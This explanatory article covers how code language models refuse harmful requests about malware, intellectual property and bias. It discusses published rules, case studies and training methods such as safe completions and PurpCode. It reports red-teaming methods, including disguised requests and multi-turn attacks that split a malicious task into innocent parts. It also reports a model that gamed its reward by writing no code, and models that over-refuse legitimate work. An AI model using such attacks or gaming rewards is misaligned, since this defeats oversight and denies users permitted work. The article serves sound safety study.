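# How code language models refuse harmful requests about intellectual property, malware and bias, and where refusal fails

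## Code models, refusals and the three kinds of harm

A code language model is a language model used to write, complete, translate or explain program code. Some specialise in code, and others are general-purpose assistants that also program. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, such as those for working malware, a tool that defeats copy protection, or a function that marks people down because of their sex or ethnicity. A refusal is a response that declines the request and supplies none of what the user asked for. Models sometimes supply the harmful code anyway, and sometimes decline legitimate requests. Researchers call the second failure a false refusal or over-refusal.

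### How a request reaches the model

The simplest use of code models is completion, where a programmer types the beginning of a function and the model proposes the rest. In repository-level completion, the model also draws on other files in the project. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a file that handles orders in a web application. The model must write the body of a function that fetches a user's orders, but the helper functions are in a different file. Completion leaves little room for refusal because the programmer has not asked a question and the tool outputs only code.

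In a chat, the programmer describes the program they want, or pastes in some code and asks for a change. The company that runs the product usually puts a system prompt before this message, a block of standing instructions that the user may never see. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, assembles its initial prompt. Every item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have, from most to least: system, developer, user, and the model's own earlier messages. Before the user's request, such as "add an architecture diagram", Codex inserts a description of the permissions in force (which folders it may write to, when it must ask before running a command), any saved instructions, and a note of the current folder and command shell.

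Codex is a coding agent, meaning a code language model that can also read files, run commands and edit a project over many steps. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from earlier code generators partly by their autonomy and by a scope that covers the whole development cycle rather than just snippets. The agent works in a loop. The model produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists files. If it requests a tool, the surrounding software runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival agent, gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant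 files, and run the tests again. Bolin notes that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls.

Refusal is harder to identify in this setting. Much of what the model reads comes from files and command outputs, so whether a request like "finish this function" is harmful may depend on the file that contains the function. Bolin also points out that an agent's main output is often the code it writes on the user's machine, and the closing message only signals that the work is over. If the agent has already written most of a harmful program, declining in that message does not count as a refusal.

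### Four kinds of response

*Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) sorts models' responses to Hammurabi's Code, its set of harmful programming requests, into four kinds. A model can refuse, or it can give a harmless answer, which withholds the harmful part and offers safe, related help. It can also supply what the user asked for with a warning, or comply without one.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that scores job applicants and takes ten points off every woman. A refusal is a sentence or two with no code. A harmless answer would explain the objection and then offer something like this:

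```python
def score(applicant):
    points = 2 * applicant.years_experience
    if applicant.passed_skills_test:
        points += 10
    return points
```

Full compliance would contain only the ten-point penalty, while an answer with a warning would also contain a remark that using the penalty in hiring may be illegal.

The term harmful compliance covers responses that fulfil a harmful request, whether or not they include a warning. Al-Kaswan and colleagues reject the argument that a warning makes such a response harmless by alerting the user to the risk and inviting second thoughts. They argue that a warning moves responsibility onto a user who may ignore it, and that it can give the false impression that the response has adequate safeguards. Their argument looks right for malware, because someone who asks for ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays) presumably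 knows what it does. It is less clear-cut for licences, because a programmer may not know that a piece of code carries conditions and might act on the warning, although they would still have the code.

The line between a refusal and a harmless answer is also blurry, and the people who labelled responses for *Code Red!* sometimes disagreed about how much help a response must give to count as an answer. Developers have reason to prefer a harmless answer where possible, because a flat refusal doesn't help people who had a good reason to ask. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses harmless ones less often.

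### Malicious requests and insecure code

People use "code safety" for two largely unrelated problems. A malicious-code request is a request for software whose purpose is to do harm. Insecure code arises when a user asks for something ordinary, such as a login page, and the model writes one that an attacker could break into. The model has no reason to refuse the request for a login page, but it should write a more secure one.

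In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, Young and Moody (2026) complain that the literature routinely conflates tests of refusal with tests of security. To test refusal, researchers ask the model for malicious software and record whether it declines. To test security, they set it routine tasks and audit the resulting code for exploitable bugs. A model that refuses every malware request could still do badly on a security test such as SecRepoBench, which, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, sets 318 tasks in C and C++ that cover 15 types of weakness.

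People probably confuse refusing malware requests with writing secure code partly because some benchmarks test both. The first release of Meta's CyberSecEval, in 2023, included 1,000 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks and a separate test of how readily models suggest insecure code. According to Young and Moody, its main finding was that more capable models suggest insecure code more readily. This finding comes from the insecure-code test, so it does not show that more capable models are worse at refusing malware requests. Secure coding is a large field with its own benchmarks and remedies, and refusal plays almost no part in it.

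Explaining malware also differs from writing it. "How does a keylogger work?" (a keylogger secretly records what someone types) is a request for knowledge found in any security textbook, while "Write me a keylogger" is a request for the program. Young and Moody report that thirteen code-specialised models refused requests for code less often than matching requests for information, the opposite of what one would expect. The models almost always refused the information requests, and their refusal rates for code were lower by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Young and Moody used their own benchmark and have not published it, so the numbers deserve some caution. If they hold up, a model's refusal to explain malware is poor evidence that it will refuse to write it.

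### Harm that users request and harm that they do not

Refusal presupposes a request that is itself objectionable. Malware, intellectual property and bias meet that condition to very different degrees.

With malware, a model usually has a request it can refuse, because someone who wants malicious software has to ask for it, or at least for its parts, even if they disguise the purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its Claude models for malicious ends, including cyber operations. These are only the cases the company caught, so they show that the demand exists but not how large it is.

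At least one benchmark is an exception, because its prompts don't ask for anything harmful. In 2025 Chen and colleagues built Scam2Prompt, a tool that takes a known scam website and generates innocent requests that a developer in the same line of business might make. The resulting benchmark, which Young and Moody include in their review, contains 1,559 harmless-looking prompts to which models responded with code that contained scam web addresses. Across the models in the wider test, the rate of malicious code ranged from 12.7% to 43.8%. Those rates are a poor guide to everyday programming, because Chen and colleagues kept only prompts that had already produced malicious code from all four models used to build the set. They do show that a programmer can receive malicious code without asking for it, and a model that refused these prompts would be refusing ordinary work.

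Intellectual property harm can arise in two ways. In the first, a user asks for something harmful, such as a key generator for commercial software, a way around the restrictions on a film, or code that strips a watermark. The model can refuse these requests much as it refuses requests for malware. In the second, the model reproduces memorised code, which is code from its training data repeated exactly or nearly exactly. This can happen when the user has typed only the first line of a sorting routine, so there is no harmful request to refuse. GitHub compares suggestions from Copilot, its coding assistant, with an index of all the public repositories on its site, and reports in its documentation that matches typically occur in less than one percent of suggestions. That small share can still add up to many matches because programmers use Copilot throughout the day, and the search does not cover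 private repositories or code hosted elsewhere. Whether a match is an infringement depends on the licence and on what the programmer does next.

Of the three kinds of harm, bias is the least suited to refusal. Al-Kaswan and colleagues define biased code generation to include code that discriminates "either intentionally or unintentionally", and refusal has trouble mainly with the unintentional cases. If a user asks for the ten-point penalty in the function that scores job applicants, the model can decline. But a user might ask only for a function that ranks applicants, and the model might add, unprompted, a line that uses the applicant's sex. That user has not made a harmful request, and may well not notice the line, because it looks like any other and the program runs without error. Refusing would deprive the user of a useful function and would do nothing about the tendency that produced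 the line. The better response is the same function without that line, so this is a question of code quality, closer to the insecure login page than to ransomware.

### The layers that can stop harmful output

Trained refusal is only one way a product can stop harmful code. Instructions in the prompt can add prohibitions for a particular product or project. Safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or responses, can block them. Output filters check the finished code before it reaches the user. Access limits determine who may use a capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stack of defenses against cyber misuse that combines trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection of abuse after the fact. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also counts writing policies and testing models as layers.

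The layers interact. According to OpenAI, Astra's trained behaviour changes for users the company flags as potentially high-risk, and the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests (requests whose product can serve both legitimate and harmful ends). Instructions in the prompt can be lost in long sessions. When a session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may not survive. Rules that are also in a file the agent reloads avoid this problem.

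Which layer helps depends largely on the harm. An output filter is the natural tool for copied code because it checks the code itself, whatever the user asked. Copilot can discard matching suggestions, although GitHub's *Find matching code* mentions products that do not support this "Block" mode and only show a reference to the original. Limits on access make most sense for malware. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals vetted by the company face fewer blocks, while the classifiers may interrupt other people's malware analysis. An earlier version of the same page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, put ransomware development in a separate category that the company blocked by default and did not unblock through the ordinary application.

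Unrequested bias has no equally natural extra layer of protection. Checking who the user is doesn't help when they asked for an innocent function, and there is no index of discriminatory code to compare a suggestion with. Screening prompts can catch blatant requests for biased code, but refusal could already handle those. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that most of the prompts that OpenAI's service rejected with an error as harmful came from their biased-code category.

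It can be hard to tell from the outside which layer stopped a response. Al-Kaswan and colleagues watched some Google models begin an answer, break off, and append a stock apology, and they inferred that a separate system was reading the output. They scored such responses as harmless because they thought the product should be judged as a whole. That is reasonable from a user's perspective, but it is less informative about the model, because anyone who runs the model without the surrounding system loses whatever protection it supplied.

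## Deciding which requests to refuse

Before training a code model to refuse requests, its developer has to decide which ones it should refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that bear on this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a set of instructions to the model. OpenAI trains its models to follow it but says they don't yet fully do so. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* instead tells customers what they may do with Claude. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values Claude should have, is closer to the Model Spec. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing, names those values as the aim of the later stages of training.

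A customer can break a usage policy with a request that the model had no reason to refuse. OpenAI gives spam and scams as examples. Its usage policies ban them, but it considers them hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because the harm lies in how people use the text afterwards. The same is true of a lot of code, such as a script that sends a thousand emails, which works the same way whether or not the recipients signed up.

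OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since the October 2025 version described here. The *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own limits, along with unspecified small edits, but nothing about malware, intellectual property or discrimination.

### What the published rules cover

Anthropic's policy is the more specific of the two on malicious code. It bans creating or distributing malware, tools for denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), and tools that monitor devices without the system owner's authorization. It exempts security research and testing on systems the user owns or has permission to test. Whether a request is allowed therefore often depends on permission, which the model usually can't check. Anthropic added this section in 2025, citing the risk that coding agents would make malware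 and large-scale abuse easier.

OpenAI covers malware mainly through general rules. The model must not give detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities, and it must refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour. These are "root" rules, the highest of five levels of authority, so a company that builds a product on the model cannot override them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its library assistant that it may output any book in full, but the assistant should still decline and offer a summary.

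The library example falls under OpenAI's rule on intellectual property, which requires the model to respect creators and their rights while trying to be helpful. OpenAI's other examples are song lyrics and a paywalled news article, so a programmer has to guess how the rule applies to software licences. Anthropic bans infringing intellectual property rights, and separately bans plagiarism and submitting AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution, but it doesn't mention open-source licences.

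OpenAI tells the model not to show preference based on protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. For example, the model should give a mathematical proof the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. That example is about the model's own judgments. OpenAI has another example that is a better guide for code that someone else will run. If a user wants a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, the model should write it without the exclusion rather than refuse. If the user wants to exclude parents, the model should write the advertisement as requested. Anthropic bans discriminatory practices based on protected attributes such as caste and disability.

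### Tests for dual-use requests

These rules settle the obvious cases, but dual-use requests are harder. Benchmarks often leave them out. Al-Kaswan and colleagues, for instance, discarded dual-use prompts when they built Hammurabi's Code, so a good score there is little evidence of how a model handles them. In practice, five considerations largely determine whether to refuse, though neither company presents them as a checklist.

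OpenAI puts a lot of weight on stated intent. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should give the answer, 4π/3 cubic metres. If the user wants help building the bomb and needs the volume to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse. It also shouldn't refuse and then give the formula for an ordinary sphere. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has announced an illicit aim would implicitly endorse it. The test is weak as a way of preventing harm, because the formula is in school textbooks and a malicious user can keep quiet about the purpose.

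When a user hasn't stated a purpose, it helps to consider who is likely to be asking. A model gives roughly the same answer to everyone who sends the same text, so the developer is choosing a policy for all of them. OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person. Suppose that 199 of every 200 people who ask for a network scanner look after their own networks, and that good scanners are free to download. Refusing would inconvenience the 199 and barely slow down the other person. The proportions are presumably very different for ransomware, and the average person is a poor guide to who is asking for it.

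Severe potential harm can justify refusing a request even when the people sending it probably mean well. A small chance of contributing to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, might matter more than a large chance of contributing to a prank. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve their least flexible rules for the worst outcomes. OpenAI's list of critical harms includes creating cyber weapons. Claude's constitution contains hard constraints that the model must follow even if it considers them unethical. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 was the first Claude model to criticise that requirement.

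OpenAI also considers how freely available the help is, but only in some cases. The model may translate, summarise or reformat most restricted material that the user has pasted in, because the user already has it and many other tools could do the same. But it must not give out a person's private details just because they are somewhere online, and it must not explain how to make a dangerous drug, even when the question is historical.

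Lastly, the decision also depends on whether the code runs as delivered. OpenAI evidently had prose in mind when it distinguished a general overview from detailed, actionable steps. Applied to software, the distinction separates explaining a keylogger from writing one, since a working program is about as actionable as help can be. Unfinished code is harder to classify, but the permission to transform pasted material doesn't extend to filling in missing parts or correcting instructions meant for harm. The model should therefore refuse a user who pastes most of a keylogger and asks for the last function, even though it would be writing only a few lines.

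### A remote access tool

Suppose a company's IT department asks for a program that lets helpdesk staff see and control employees' computers. Anthropic's rules support writing it because the company owns the machines, so the request fits their exemption. OpenAI's rules also support it because nothing about the request suggests illicit intent.

Anthropic's rules are less clear if helpdesk staff want to watch an employee's screen without the employee knowing. The rule on monitoring devices requires authorization from the system's owner, which is the company. The rule on surveillance bans tracking a person's online activities or communications without that person's consent, which here means the employee's. Anthropic doesn't explain which rule takes precedence when the owner agrees and the person being watched does not. The same problem arises when a parent owns a teenager's phone. In the helpdesk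 tool, the model can avoid the conflict by adding a prompt that the employee must accept before each session, which is sensible for a support tool anyway.

In the second version, the user wants to reach their own home computer from work. Both sets of rules also support a full answer here. The model can't verify who owns the computer, and the program would work equally well on somebody else's, but under OpenAI's rules the model presumes good intent in such cases.

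The requested features are probably better evidence than the claim of ownership. Someone connecting to their own desktop has no obvious need for a program that hides from the computer's user, although a researcher testing whether security software can detect such programs might. Anthropic bans persistent remote access tools that operate below a system's normal security levels only when they are unauthorized, so its exemption for the user's own systems would seem to cover this one. A reasonable response is to write an ordinary, visible remote access program. That follows the spirit of both documents, but neither clearly requires it.

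In the third version, the user asks for a tool to install secretly on a partner's laptop. Both companies' rules support refusing, even though under OpenAI's the model would write much the same program for the helpdesk. If the user then claims that the laptop is their own, OpenAI's general guidance is to keep taking the earlier context into account where it is plausibly still relevant, so the model should still refuse. This protection is lost if the user starts a new conversation, unless another part of the product keeps track of their earlier requests.

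### A GPL function without its notice

The GPL is a copyleft licence, which lets people reuse code on condition that any derivative works they distribute carry the same terms. A user might paste in a GPL-licensed C function and ask for a Python version without the comment that names the author and the licence.

OpenAI's rules favour doing the translation. OpenAI uses translating user-provided text as a standard example of a permitted transformation, and it tells the model to assume that the user has the rights to the material. That may well be true, since the user might have written the function and could then generally release it on other terms. The user might also never distribute the translation, in which case the GPL's conditions on distribution wouldn't apply. The licence notice is harder to deal with, because a model that drops it without comment might help an honest programmer forget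 an obligation. The most useful response is probably to translate the function, keep the notice and mention why, which the rules permit but don't require.

Suppose the user adds that their company will sell the result as closed-source software and wants no trace of where it came from. The user has now stated an intention to break the licence, which Anthropic's bans on infringement and on work without proper attribution seem to cover. Under both sets of rules, the model should refuse to remove the notice. It is less clear whether the model should still translate the function, since the user can delete the notice in seconds even if the translation keeps it. OpenAI's treatment of the bomb-builder suggests refusing the whole request, because the user has said what the help is for.

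Users also commonly paste only the body of the function, without the notice, and the model may or may not recognise the code. Neither company explains whether the model should try to identify the code's origin or restore a missing notice. OpenAI acknowledges that the model often lacks the context to judge whether a user has the rights to some content, and that blocking or monitoring outside the model may have to deal with misuse. The rules don't cover the legal question of whether a translation infringes copyright at all.

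### A loan score that uses postcode

A lender might ask for a function that scores loan applicants by income, repayment history and postcode. A postcode isn't a protected attribute, but it can act as a proxy for ethnicity where people of different ethnicities live in different neighbourhoods. The function could therefore disadvantage one ethnic group without using ethnicity as an input.

Anthropic treats credit as a high-risk area. When Claude helps decide who gets a loan, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the recommendation and the lender to tell the applicant that AI was involved. These requirements don't apply to the use of a fixed rule or formula where the model exercises no judgment about the individual. A function that Claude writes once and the lender runs thousands of times therefore appears to be exempt. This is odd, because the judgment about postcodes went into the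 formula when Claude wrote it, and the formula applies to every applicant. Anthropic's ban on discrimination doesn't clearly cover such a function, since Anthropic doesn't mention proxies. OpenAI's rule on fairness has the same weakness, although its instruction to ignore irrelevant details might lead a model to question whether postcode belongs in the score.

The right response depends on why the lender wants the postcode. If it is only to check that an address exists, the model has no reason to object. If it is to mark down districts because a particular ethnic group lives there, the discriminatory aim is explicit, and the roommate example supports writing the function without that factor. In an ordinary request, postcode is one input among several and the lender gives no reason for including it. The rules support writing the function in that case and don't require the model to mention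 the risk, but a good answer would mention it and suggest comparing approval rates across groups before the lender uses the score. Refusing would probably achieve little, because the lender could add a postcode column without help.

### Asking for the purpose first

In all three cases, the right response depends on facts that the user has and the model lacks, so the model could ask for them. OpenAI forbids its models to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, and gives "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" as an example of a wrong response. Anthropic, however, counts it as an improvement that Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier in conversations than its predecessor, for instance by asking what a requested artifact is for before starting work.

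There are good arguments for OpenAI's position. Asking users to justify a request makes honest users explain themselves to software, while malicious users will lie. If the model accepts any answer, the question stops only malicious users who admit their intent, and they are probably rare.

Questions are more useful when the answer changes what the model builds. Asking the helpdesk whether employees should approve each session is an ordinary question about requirements, which OpenAI's rules allow. If a user claims to run a helpdesk but insists that employees must never notice the program, the model has a reason to be suspicious. Even a user who lies about the purpose might end up with a program that announces itself on screen, which is much less useful for spying. Coding agents in particular should ask early, since they write files as they go.

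### Who should decide

The disagreement about questions is part of a larger one about how much to leave to the user. One view is that developers should refuse whenever harm is plausible. The best argument for it is that the people who would be harmed have no part in the conversation. Someone whose partner secretly installs a remote access tool on their laptop never agreed to that risk, so the user's freedom doesn't settle whether the model should help. A working program also lets people carry out attacks they couldn't have written themselves, and they can copy and reuse it. Legitimate users can recover from a refusal more easily than victims can recover from ransomware, since they can often rephrase the request or find another tool, and professionals may be able to apply for special access, such as the tiers for approved defenders described in OpenAI's *Changelog*.

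The trouble with this view is that harm is nearly always plausible. A script that deletes old files could delete someone else's, and almost anything that helps administer a network also helps attack one. A model that followed the principle literally would be useless for system administration. Milder versions can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that, on cyber-related tests in its coding agent, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

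Makers of models tuned not to refuse on moral grounds take the opposing view, that the user should decide. The strongest version of this view accepts that misuse happens. A compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) works the same way whatever the software is for, and society holds the person who misuses the software responsible. The user generally has more information about the situation than the model does, including who owns the laptop and who wrote the GPL function. A model that acts on guesses will sometimes treat honest people as suspects, and on this view a private company has no special authority to do that.

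A handful of companies write rules for people all over the world, who disagree about religion, sex, politics and how far copyright should reach. Even a ban on discrimination involves choosing which groups to protect and what counts as a good reason for treating people differently. OpenAI's two roommate advertisements show such a choice, and someone from another country might choose differently. If most people get their programming help from the same few models, one company's choice becomes the default everywhere, including in places where few people support it.

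OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it warns that if a model obeyed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be ruling on morality very broadly. The Model Spec places as many instructions as it can at the lowest level of authority, where context alone can override them, and it tells the model to help with a tobacco company's business plan without moral judgment. The remaining dispute is about the root rules, which no user can override.

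The cultural argument seems much stronger for some of these rules than for others. People sincerely disagree about whether a lender may use postcodes and how far a licence should bind a programmer, and in both cases a regulator or copyright holder can usually pursue an identifiable company. It is hard to think of a culture that approves of ransomware against hospitals. If the decision is left to the user in that case, the attacker makes it, and the law may be of little help if the attacker is anonymous or abroad. A developer could consistently let users decide most moral questions and still have its models refuse to write malware. Removing all refusals ignores that distinction. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models were significantly more harmful than the models they were built from, a difference they attribute to design choices.

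When anyone can download a model's weights, users already largely decide which requests it refuses. Anthropic can warn, restrict or ban a customer who breaks its policy, because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or its partners control. OpenAI said when it released its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 that it had designed them for teams that want to run and customise them on their own infrastructure. The developer has no account to suspend when someone runs a model that way. Terms of use might still restrain a business that worries about being sued, but they won't do much to stop an anonymous user who wants malware.

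## Training a code model to refuse

Rules like those in the Model Spec have no effect until a model is trained to follow them. A code model first learns from a huge amount of text and code to continue whatever it is given, including malware. Developers add refusals afterwards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual order, in which supervised fine-tuning sets the model's basic behaviour and reinforcement learning then refines it.

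### Examples, preferences and written rules

Supervised fine-tuning needs requests paired with good responses. For example, "write me ransomware" might be paired with a polite two-sentence refusal. The developer also needs plenty of legitimate requests with full answers, or the model may learn to decline anything that mentions encryption. Training makes the model more likely to produce the example response, so it rewards only imitation. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) object in *PurpCode* that good responses are expensive to collect and that the method does badly in unfamiliar situations.

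In preference training, the developer samples several responses to the same request and asks people or another model to compare them. The developer trains a reward model on these judgments so that it can score any response, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more common. Direct preference optimization is a variant that skips the separate reward model. Either way, the model learns to give the kind of response the labellers preferred, even if they preferred a thorough answer to a suspicious request over a refusal. OpenAI's rule-based rewards reduce this problem by breaking the safety policy into clauses and giving feedback on each one.

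A third method, deliberative alignment, teaches the model to reason over written rules before it answers. OpenAI used it for its o1 and o3 models. Each training request has a safety category, and each category has a written specification of the rules. The developer puts the specification in front of the request, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A judge model with access to the specification discards the unsafe answers. The developer then removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Because the recorded reasoning refers to the rules, the model learns to recall them when they are not in the prompt. A reinforcement learning stage rewards the model for complying or refusing correctly.

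This method requires people to write good rules rather than thousands of ideal refusals by hand. It seems well suited to code, where a request to explain a keylogger and a request to write one can share most of their words. But it can't supply missing facts, such as who owns the laptop the keylogger would run on.

### From refusals to safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI's safety training mostly taught models to either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, both asking for the same technical values. OpenAI's o3 answered the first in full and refused the second, which was phrased slightly more bluntly. The answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases, so o3 was evidently reacting to what the wording suggested about the user's intent.

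Yuan and colleagues consider this approach especially unsuitable for dual-use areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A programmer who asks how attackers get past login pages may want to protect their own. A general explanation would help the programmer and tell an attacker little new, but a working tool might help the attacker a lot. If the model can only comply or refuse, the developer has to choose between turning away the programmer and helping the attacker.

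OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, is called safe completions. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a short reason and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response receives two scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 if the response fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and between 0 and 1 for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h counts direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal.

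Suppose a user asks for a program that tries stolen passwords on many websites. A working program might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. OpenAI multiplies the two scores, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A response that declines but explains how a website's owner can detect such attempts might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the working program would get 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would favor refusing only slightly.

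OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The test is now whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user seemed to be seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. As under the Model Spec, the model should still refuse a user who clearly states a harmful aim.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which is more realistic but shows less about the effect of safety training because the two models differ in many other ways. The test set had about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and a reasoning model graded four responses to each.

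GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain is expected, because the scale gives bare refusals the lowest score and the training discourages them.

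The human evaluation is more convincing because the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. They judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties. The pattern was similar when they compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses as safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful 56% of the time and o3 32% of the time.

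In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the category that includes cybersecurity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor, since the model's unsafe responses were generally less severe. They may be right, but the main results don't separate cybersecurity from other illicit behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about code.

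The method may also work less well for programs than for prose, since a working program can't be made gradually vaguer the way an explanation can. For a malicious-code request, a safe completion would usually be a harmless answer, such as a defensive tool. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in research towards such responses, though its own method keeps the boundary between complying and refusing and is designed to make the refusals more constructive.

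### PurpCode

PurpCode adapts deliberative alignment to programming. Liu and colleagues, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, wanted a model that would refuse to help with cyberattacks and would write secure code. They published their data and training software, so their account is far more detailed than anything the companies provide. Their main model, PurpCode-32B, is based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B.

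The malicious requests came from logs of real chatbot conversations and from existing safety datasets, and 24,000 remained after near-duplicates were removed. The real requests were mostly about breaking into systems, while those written by experts or generated by models covered the topics more evenly. There were also 17,500 disguised versions, most of them single messages and the rest longer conversations that become harmful step by step.

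Liu and colleagues derived their secure-coding requests from vulnerable code. They gathered 91,974 pieces of possibly vulnerable code and kept the 7,288 in which an automated analyser confirmed a flaw. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then wrote 69,000 requests likely to elicit code with similar flaws. Most of the prompts in the reinforcement learning stage were about code security. There were 78,000 of these, compared with 46,000 ordinary programming tasks, 11,000 basic security questions and only 8,000 prompts about malicious requests.

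The first training stage is rule learning. The model being trained is given the relevant rules and writes eight responses to each prompt, each with an analysis followed by an answer. The rules require it to analyse the user's intent and then either refuse or help with the safe part of the request. They also list what is allowed, such as explaining security concepts, and include hints about the particular flaw the prompt might cause. Automated checks test the responses, and the model trains on one that passes, if there is one.

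In one example, a user asks for a script that sends an email and reports whether it was delivered, and tells the model not to consider security. The model refuses to write code that intentionally omits security measures. This refusal looks wrong, since the model could have written a secure script.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. At first, a response earned a reward of 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise, but the model learned to write no code, because that always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the reward for secure-coding tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for insecure code.

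The effect of the 0.8 reward for a refusal depends on the model's other attempts. The algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the model writes one secure program, two insecure ones and a refusal, the average is 0.45, so training reinforces the refusal. If it writes three secure programs and a refusal, the average is 0.95, so training discourages the refusal. The reward therefore discourages needless refusals mainly where the model can already write secure code.

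Liu and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on a smaller model with 14 billion parameters. The numbers are percentages, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks (CyberSecEval) | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.2 |
| Safe responses to university attack teams | 96.1 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
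| Secure code for university attack teams | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 |
| Legitimate cyber-related requests answered (CyberSecEval) | 90.1 | 93.9 | 97.9 |

PurpCode's training barely changed how the model handled malicious requests, because the starting model already gave almost no harmful help on these tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop from 99.1% to 96.2% to chance and report slight improvements for the larger model. The training clearly improved secure coding and reduced false refusals. Crediting it with most of PurpCode's high refusal scores would be a mistake, especially since every model in the study had a system prompt with general safety rules.

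PurpCode-32B gave safe responses in 98.2% of the conversations from the university attack teams, compared with 96.4% for o4-mini and 91.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The teams had designed these conversations to defeat a smaller PurpCode model, which makes the result more impressive. PurpCode-32B resisted 87.8% of attacks spread over several messages. Sonnet 4 resisted 95.1% according to one version of the paper and 70.7% according to the other, so it is hard to tell which of the two did better.

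The attack teams came from the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest in which five university teams attacked models that five other teams had trained. PurpCode won among the defending teams. Liu and colleagues had noticed that few public malicious prompts were requests for runnable code, so for the contest they wrote 387 short phrases in 13 categories of malicious code, including ransomware and keyloggers. They generated 1,800 requests from these phrases and added 1,800 conversations that split a malicious task into innocent-looking parts.

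This 8-billion-parameter contest model shows a much larger effect because it started with no safety training. Against attacks from the first tournament, its success rate rose from 32.2% to 92.1% after rule learning and 97.7% after reinforcement learning. Against attacks from the third tournament, it rose from 32.8% to 66.7% and then 81.3%. These rates count insecure code as well as help with attacks, so they are not refusal rates. The reinforcement learning stage left out the prompts about malicious requests, so the model learned to refuse them mainly from supervised examples.

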